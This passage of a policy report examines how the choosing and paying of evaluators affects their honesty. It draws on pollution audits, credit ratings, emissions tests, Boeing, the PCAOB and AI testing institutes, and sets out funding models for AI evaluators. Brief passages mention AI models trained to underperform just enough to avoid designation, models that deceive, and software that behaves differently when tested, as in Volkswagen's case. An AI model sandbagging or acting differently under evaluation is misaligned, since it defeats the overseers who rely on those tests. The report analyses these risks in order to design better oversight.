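A serious drawback of advocates is that they hide evidence that hurts their side. The agency may then continue the pilot indefinitely because one team concealed a fault and the other failed to find it. The agency could reduce this problem by giving both teams the same complete test logs. It may not have to pay for both sides, because the software company already argues for a launch. The money is better spent on somebody who represents claimants, such as a legal aid group with a technical adviser.

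Tirole also gives a reason for giving the final decision to someone else when a project goes badly. Suppose the agency has spent $4 million on software, needs another $3 million to finish it, and expects total benefits of $5 million. It would not have started if it had known the full cost, but it now does better to finish. The developer can foresee this, so it has less reason to control costs. Tirole's remedy is to leave a project with the ministry in charge while it is on budget and pass control to a stricter finance ministry if costs run over. Similarly, if the software fails its first evaluation, a state could pass the decision to continue from the agency to an official who has not already spent money on it.

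### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1965 the commission updated the estimate it had published in 1957 of the damage from a severe reactor accident. The new figures were worse, and the commission kept the work private until 1973. During hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its safety criteria.

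Congress split the AEC in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 and took over safety, while a separate energy research agency took over development. Most of the regulatory staff and rules moved to the NRC unchanged.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Some people at the NRC and at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger, but no clear warning reached operators elsewhere. In March 1979 much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

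The split removed an obvious conflict from the regulator's mandate, but it did not by itself change the regulator's habits or make information travel faster. It is hard to say how much the split improved safety, because the accident brought many other reforms four years later.

The separation has also weakened. A 2024 law required the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 an executive order required it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters of these changes argue that a regulator with no stake in building reactors had become too slow. They are describing the bias towards false alarms that arises when an evaluator is held responsible only for accidents.

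### Boeing's safety checks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is separate from the companies whose aircraft it certifies, and in 1996 Congress largely removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. But the FAA has long delegated part of its checking to the manufacturers' employees. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the staff who acted on the FAA's behalf. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of them.

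As Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to this unit. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. One of the delegated plans covered the flight computer that ran MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful earlier that year, and important FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. MCAS activated on faulty readings in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

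A congressional investigation later obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Among respondents who did the delegated work, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had the right skills and formal authority, but their careers depended on the company they were checking.

The crashes had causes besides delegation. The software was poorly designed, and the company withheld information that a fully independent tester might also have missed. The FAA also could not easily have done all the work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

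Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and prohibited their employers from interfering with them. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. Alternating lets the FAA compare the problems its own inspectors find with those Boeing's staff report.

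### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) because it doubted that the armed services were testing their own weapons honestly. The director needs Senate confirmation and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, but the secretary may still approve a weapon that did badly.

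An early case involved the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the army had spent about $1.8 billion. Its radar and computer had trouble finding targets, and the secretary cancelled it in August 1985 after disappointing tests that the new office had overseen.

The office avoids some of the drawbacks of separation. The armed services still run most of the tests, using their own soldiers and ranges, while DOT&E approves the plans and analyses the results independently. This keeps the services' knowledge in use and avoids repeating tests such as missile firings.

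In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The director kept the legal right to report to Congress, but with half as many people to check the evidence. A law can therefore protect an evaluator's right to report while letting the official whose projects it tests control its budget.

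### AI institutes with mixed duties

Government institutes that test AI models have weaker legal protection than DOT&E. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI investment and adoption. It has no power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

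On the day of the renaming, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's AI could improve public services. In July 2025 it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI. The department therefore promoted the industry, was a possible customer of two developers and housed the body that tests their models. This does not show that the institute has softened a finding, and the UK and US institutes have found faults that developers then addressed. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department's other interests affect which findings it publishes.

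The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department. It too began as a safety institute, and took its present name in June 2025. US Senator Ted Budd (2026) praised it for helping American companies and researchers evaluate their models and for publicising how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. CAISI has also reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Those findings may well be right, but the Commerce Department's job is to help American business, so it benefits when a foreign rival does badly. Readers have more reason to trust such a result if they can see the method and repeat the test.

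Senator Budd wrote in June 2026 in response to press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. He asked for publication to continue as far as possible. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. An administration that promotes AI could then influence both what the centre tested and who learned the results.

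Some work still came out through a partner. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published a test of AI models' risks in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership*, 2026). But Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the partnership brings in another interested party.

A statute would make the centre more secure. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). DOT&E's experience suggests that such a law should also protect the centre's staffing and its right to publish. A proposal for compulsory CAISI tests would let developers release a model if the centre missed its deadline, which the Institute for Security and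 Technology identified as a related weakness. A government could then weaken the tests simply by keeping the centre short of staff.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that moved much of the responsibility for testing the most capable models towards the security agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

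The process sets a threshold for "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides whether a model meets it. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which they help the government choose. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

In practice, developers had reason to doubt that they could refuse. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it broadly after the administration agreed in July. The administration completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*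 argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one branch of government can secretly set the standard, choose who gets early access and approve a release.

A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* makes the narrower criticism that the NSA helps set the benchmark and its director also rules on which models meet it. If the agency mistakenly delays a harmless model or misses a dangerous one, no outside expert is in a position to catch the error. Developers may also decide not to volunteer, because they can't see the benchmark or check that the agency applies it evenly.

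Combining the two tasks has advantages. The people who built a cyberattack benchmark probably understand it best, and every extra person who sees it makes a leak more likely. A published benchmark could also help developers train a model to do well on the test, or just badly enough to avoid designation.

But the NSA may also want to use the models. According to Defense One (2026), the NSA's discussions with AI companies about "access" could cover using a model through a company's service, running a version inside a government system, or security testing. Designation leads a developer to offer the government early access. An agency that wants that access therefore has a reason to set the threshold low, and nobody outside can check whether it has done so.

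The memo proposes that the agencies keep control of the benchmark and the final decision, but give the testing to federally funded research centres, which are non-profit or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. The centres would report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the evidence is undetermined. The memo estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The developers being tested would not control the centres' income. But agencies that the order puts in charge sponsor all four of the proposed centres, so the testers would be independent of the companies but not of the planner. Even so, the director would have to contradict a written technical record to decide against the centres' findings.

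More openness would also help. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but says the government should state publicly which kinds of capability lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the director decides. Congress could then judge whether the rule makes sense, even if it couldn't check each result.

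### Rules for agencies that test their own systems

Public agencies that buy ordinary AI systems mostly test them themselves, and the rules differ in how much outside checking they add.

US federal memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers AI systems that serve as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as access to government services. It gave federal agencies a year to meet its requirements for testing and for a review, which the agency can conduct internally. An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations. That officer is also the agency's official advocate for AI, so someone with a reason to want a quick launch can exempt a system from testing. The policy does not bind state agencies.

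Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires more openness. A federal department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. From level II upwards, it must have a qualified expert review the system, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. Level IV requires at least two experts. Reviewers can come from another public body, a university, a non-profit or a contractor. Because the department chooses the reviewers, it has some room to pick sympathetic ones. But a published summary lets claimants' lawyers and other experts judge whether the review was serious.

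The EU AI Act classes software that helps decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but the provider assesses its own compliance. Third-party assessment applies mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition. If a biometric system needs outside assessment and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority must assess it, rather than a private assessor chosen by the provider. That authority is usually the data protection authority, which EU law requires to be independent.

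This prevents evaluator shopping and keeps sensitive police information away from private firms. But the same authority supervises the system once it is in use. If the system later causes harm, the authority may have to investigate something it approved, and it has a reason to defend its earlier judgement.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing.

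The UK's non-binding guidance for public bodies, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, advises departments to test their own systems. It says that the most serious cases, including systems that make legal determinations about individuals, may need an external audit before deployment. A senior official or governance board still decides whether to launch and remains accountable for that decision. This is a sensible way to avoid blurring responsibility, because the official or board can use the audit to inform the decision but not to escape accountability for it.

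### What the benefit agency should keep

The agency can safely keep some of the work. Its caseworkers should write test claims, and its technical staff should test each version of the software as it arrives, because they will find faults faster than outsiders would, and faults are easier to fix early. The director should also keep the decision to launch, so that one identifiable person is accountable for it, but should set the limit on wrong refusals in writing before anyone sees any test results.

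Someone who doesn't report to the director should control the final test. If the state audit office has competent staff, it could work much as DOT&E does. It would approve the test plan, choose several thousand old claims that neither the agency nor the developer has used, and analyse the raw results itself. Agency staff could still run the software. If the audit office lacks the skills, an outside firm could do the work, provided that the audit office hires it rather than the agency. The audit office should also be able to publish its report without the minister's consent.

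Suppose this separate test costs $200,000 and delays the launch by three months, which loses another $2.5 million in savings. The test might catch a fault that the agency's own staff would have missed or kept quiet about, and that would cost claimants $6 million a year. If somebody would otherwise notice the fault after a year, the test is worth its total cost of $2.7 million only if it has at least a 45% chance of catching such a fault. If the fault would go unnoticed for five years, a 9% chance is enough. Claimants often can't tell that a refusal is wrong, so five years is quite possible.

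Most of the cost comes from the delay. If the audit office chooses its claims and agrees on the plan while the developer is still building the software, it might delay the launch by only one month. The break-even chances then fall to about 17% and 3%. An agency that brings in the evaluator only after announcing a launch date will find separation much more expensive and will be under more pressure to skip it.

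## What other industries show about who chooses and pays the evaluator

If the state audit office hires the testing firm, the firm has less reason to please the benefit agency or the software company. The best evidence on whether this changes what evaluators report comes from older industries, where outsiders check factories, bonds, cars and company accounts.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state pollution board. The rules barred auditors from serving a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

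*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had never taken.

The economists worked with the board on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, a control group of 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the economists also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to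 the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control factories. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers, and 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Of the colleges' readings, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, 85% of the auditors' readings met the limits, compared with 56% of the colleges', so the auditors had falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

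The new arrangements cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still understated pollution. At the treatment factories, 39% of reported particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Audit firms reported differently depending on the terms they worked under, so the new scheme did not only attract more honest auditors. Some firms, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, worked for both groups of factories at once. A firm's reports on treatment factories were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than the same firm's reports on control factories. Extra income alone is also unlikely to have made auditors honest, because a firm would have had that income in both groups. The comparison is less precise when the researchers also use the colleges' readings to allow for true pollution. The improvement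 is then smaller, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the new terms had no effect.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treatment factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty control factories, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

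Inspecting factories more often achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same economists to the study's funder, describes a parallel trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but the preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

The audit experiment cannot show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every treatment factory received all four. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and the economists doubted that some would work alone. An auditor can accept higher pay and still invent the readings. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on sampling if the fee doesn't cover its cost. Random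 assignment helped meet the condition for honest reporting by reducing what auditors lost by being honest, and backchecks helped by making dishonesty easier to detect.

Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects. Reported pollution at treatment factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently backchecked also reported more accurately at control factories. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes could explain the results.

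Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. The pollution board introduced random assignment and set fees in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required somebody to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still only reading the audit reports and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. Gujarat had adopted the changes it could make in its compliance software, but not the one that required sending people to factories. The partial reform may therefore not cut false reports by 80%, as the full reform did.

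India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also call for random assignment of auditors. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines, and other clauses refer to auditors who take assignments from a project's owner. The auditors' independence will depend on which clauses officials follow.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once paid for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

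*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. On average, they rose by about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

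This doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. But its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply been correcting its earlier harshness, its other ratings should have risen too.

The agencies did much more damage before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's employees told the commission that the company had put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation after it went public. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the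 team that issued the ratings, so the agency apparently could have sold more accurate ratings than it did. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so payment by issuers was not the only cause of the failures.

Defenders of the agencies argue that reputation should keep them honest. As *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* explains the argument, an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth risking it. But the paper also notes that several studies have found that who pays affects the ratings. In one, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

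A reputation for accuracy has some value. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors who had one could charge more. But auditors there still made many false reports, and the rating agencies gave bad ratings even though a few well-known firms dominated their market. A bad rating can take years to hurt an agency's reputation, but the agency receives its fee immediately.

Charging investors instead would create other conflicts, because investors who own a bond benefit from a high rating, while those betting against it benefit from a low one. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings favoured their clients' positions, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers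 shop for high ratings but argues that ending the practice would not by itself make ratings accurate.

### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages and other businesses to test cars' emissions. It fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the stations can't compete on price. Most stations also sell repairs and servicing, which can bring in thousands of dollars a year from one customer. A station that fails a car risks losing that business.

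*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Stations passed 93% of cars on average, and the pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). Since only 7% of cars fail, each nearby rival leads a station to pass about 1 in 100 cars that should fail. The estimate rose to 0.09 points when the researchers allowed for differences in the cars and neighbourhoods.

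The stations' locations were not random, so areas with many stations might have had cleaner cars for some other reason. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by the police or a power company. These stations cannot lose customers, and having other stations nearby did not raise their pass rates.

The researchers also used a difference in how the rules treated older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing a car's stored error codes, but the car's self-checks then stay incomplete until somebody has driven it for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, and newer cars with only one, which made the older cars easier to pass fraudulently. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on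 the newer ones. Cleaner cars probably wouldn't explain such a sharp break at one model year.

New stations responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established station. New stations had few loyal customers and could not attract more by cutting the price.

Competition between neighbouring stations explains only part of the cheating, since even a station with no rival nearby can lose a customer who is willing to drive further. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test, in New York, California and Mexico, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

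Competition seems to have had a similar effect on credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. More evaluators may lower prices and shorten queues, but they also have more reason to be lenient if the party being tested chooses among them.

### Company audits after Sarbanes-Oxley

American companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Congress kept this arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after frauds at Enron and WorldCom and the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had testified that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

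The Act instead restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. An audit firm that also earns large consulting fees from a company has more to lose by challenging that company's accounts. Rating agencies have kept a large business in other services. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from other services.

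Congress also created an outside inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. For each audit it selects, it checks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

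More than two decades after the Act, the PCAOB still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the combined rate for the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025.

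The Big Four's inspection results improved remarkably fast. At Ernst & Young, inspectors found 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 and only 3 out of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the four firms' combined deficiency rate would have been 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and notes that the PCAOB has not explained the larger drop. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the board's leadership was replaced and its budget cut within the past year, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. The auditors may have improved or the inspectors may have become more lenient, and somebody independent would have to repeat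 a sample of the inspections to find out.

The rates are also hard to compare from year to year because the PCAOB does not choose all its audits at random. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* reports that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, and that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The centre represents the audit industry, but the PCAOB (2026) agrees that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. The small number of corrections does not prove that the accounts were right, though, because a company corrects an error only after somebody finds it.

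### What carries over to AI

A testing firm that hopes for more work from a software company has much the same motive as a factory's auditor or a garage. Only the Gujarat study randomised who worked under which terms, but the evidence from bonds and cars also suggests that evaluators favour those who choose and pay them.

Whether the Gujarat remedies would work for AI depends partly on what the evaluator measures. The engineering colleges could repeat the auditor's measurement of a pollutant at the same outlet, with the same methods, and compare the result with a legal limit. Checking for wrong refusals of benefits is fairly similar. Suppose the testing firm reports that the screening software wrongly refuses 0.5% of claims, when the true figure is 2%. If the audit office backchecks 1,000 claims, it will find about 20 wrong refusals instead of the 5 it would expect. A rule of investigating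 the firm whenever there are more than ten would catch this false report about 99% of the time. If the firm's figure of 0.5% were correct, the rule would trigger an investigation only about 1% of the time.

Software is easier to recheck than a factory in one way. A factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas the audit office can keep the version of the software that the firm tested and run it again on the same claims. But somebody still has to decide which refusals were wrong, and if careful caseworkers disagree about 3% of claims, their disagreements could hide the difference between 0.5% and 2%. The same panel of caseworkers should therefore judge the claims from both the original test and the backcheck, without knowing which test a claim came from.

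Many other AI hazards have no agreed measure. No law limits how much help a language model may give with a cyberattack, and researchers have no standard unit for a model's tendency to deceive people. Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is biased. Paying for accuracy could even do harm in such cases. An evaluator whose bonus depends on matching the backcheck does best by predicting the other evaluator's findings, and it may leave out an unusual hazard that only it has found.

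Random assignment and flat fees don't require an agreed measure, so a planner could use them for these hazards too, perhaps with money from a pooled fund. The difficulty is that there may be too few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if only three firms can test for a hazard, each will evaluate the same developers repeatedly and may hope for other work from them.

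Where nobody can repeat a measurement against a known standard, an inspector can still examine the evaluator's work, much as the PCAOB does with auditors. The inspector can check that the evaluator ran the tests it described, kept the failed results and had enough evidence for its conclusion. This is weaker than a backcheck in Gujarat, because an evaluator can carefully document a test that misses the hazard.

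Even a precise measurement can mislead if the product behaves differently during a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that could detect a test and change how the cars ran. An honest auditor and an honest backchecker using the same laboratory test would both have recorded the car as clean. Benefit software could likewise do well on old claims that its developer has already seen and badly on new ones. The audit office should therefore take some of its backcheck claims from the live caseload after launch, without telling the developer or the testing firm in advance which ones.

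## Ways to assign, fund and license AI evaluators

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. Several arrangements could at least partly remove AI developers' power to choose and pay their evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer |
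| The developer hires from a licensed list | The developer, among firms that the state has licensed | The developer | The developer, and the state can withdraw the licence |
| A neutral body assigns | The neutral body | All developers, through compulsory fees | The neutral body |
| A government tests | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Ministers, by changing its leaders or budget |
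| Charities pay | Donors, by choosing whom to fund | Donors | Donors, and the developer can end its access |
| An insurer tests | The insurer, but the developer picks the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, and the developer can change insurers |

The power to dismiss an evaluator can matter as much as the power to choose one. Suppose a neutral body randomly assigns a software company one of four testing firms, one of which is lenient. If the company can reject a firm without giving a reason, it can keep rejecting them until it gets the lenient one.

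Outside tests of the leading AI models mostly follow the first arrangement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically invite or commission these tests. This is quick and needs no new law, but the evaluator keeps the work only while the developer is satisfied.

Governments can fund testing by charging the companies they test instead of taxpayers. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results, but they cannot choose a different reviewer.

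A private funder can also make its money harder to withdraw. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta cannot simply dismiss a member after an unwelcome ruling. But the money was meant to last six years and the board depends on Meta to top it up, so a trust like this protects an evaluator least when the money is about to run out.

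### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious version of the licensed list, which they call a regulatory market. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as no more than 500 wrong refusals in 100,000 benefit claims, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for customers. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

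A private regulator in this scheme both tests its clients and decides how they should reach the outcome. One might require a caseworker to check every refusal that involves irregular earnings, and another might retest the software each month. The government can accept both methods if wrong refusals stay under the limit. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

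LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A private regulator could then win clients by being lenient, as New York's garages apparently did when they had rivals nearby.

Supporters can reply that a lenient regulator risks its licence. Suppose that honesty costs a private regulator $250,000 on average in lost business, as it did for the testing firm in the earlier example, and that its licence is worth $10 million in future profits. The risk of losing the licence deters leniency if each lenient report has at least a 2.5% chance of leading to that loss. If the government acts only after visible harm, and a lenient report leads to visible harm 1% of the time, the expected penalty is only $100,000. If the government instead repeats one assessment in ten and catches half of the lenient ones, the expected penalty rises to $500,000, which is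 more than the business lost by being honest.

The government must also be willing to carry out the threat. If it has licensed only three firms, withdrawing one licence could leave several developers without a regulator, and the other two firms may have no staff to spare. If the government carries out the threat only half the time, the expected penalty falls to $250,000, and honesty is only slightly more profitable than leniency. It could make the threat more credible by barring a lenient firm from new work while letting it finish its existing contracts.

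A regulatory market works best when the government can measure the outcome. It can count wrong refusals, but it can't learn much about the risk of rare disasters from a clean record. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. The chance of a clean record after ten years is about 99% for the strict regulator and 90% for the lenient one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

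The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. If a licence specified the level, auditors could not attract clients by checking less closely, though they could still interpret their findings leniently.

Licensing would more clearly help clients find competent evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, observes that clients can't really tell which firms are able to do the work. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes licensing laws, and Brown's firm might gain from one, but the problem is real. A benefit agency choosing its first AI tester has little to go on except reputation, so a licence would help even if it did nothing to make testers more independent.

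### A compulsory pool

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A designation body would decide which firms qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and for what kind of work. A firm qualified to test AI tutors, for instance, would not automatically qualify to test a model's hacking skills. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees, assign the IVOs and pay them. An arbitration authority would settle disputes about access to information, and a panel of IVOs not involved in the original evaluation would review disputed findings.

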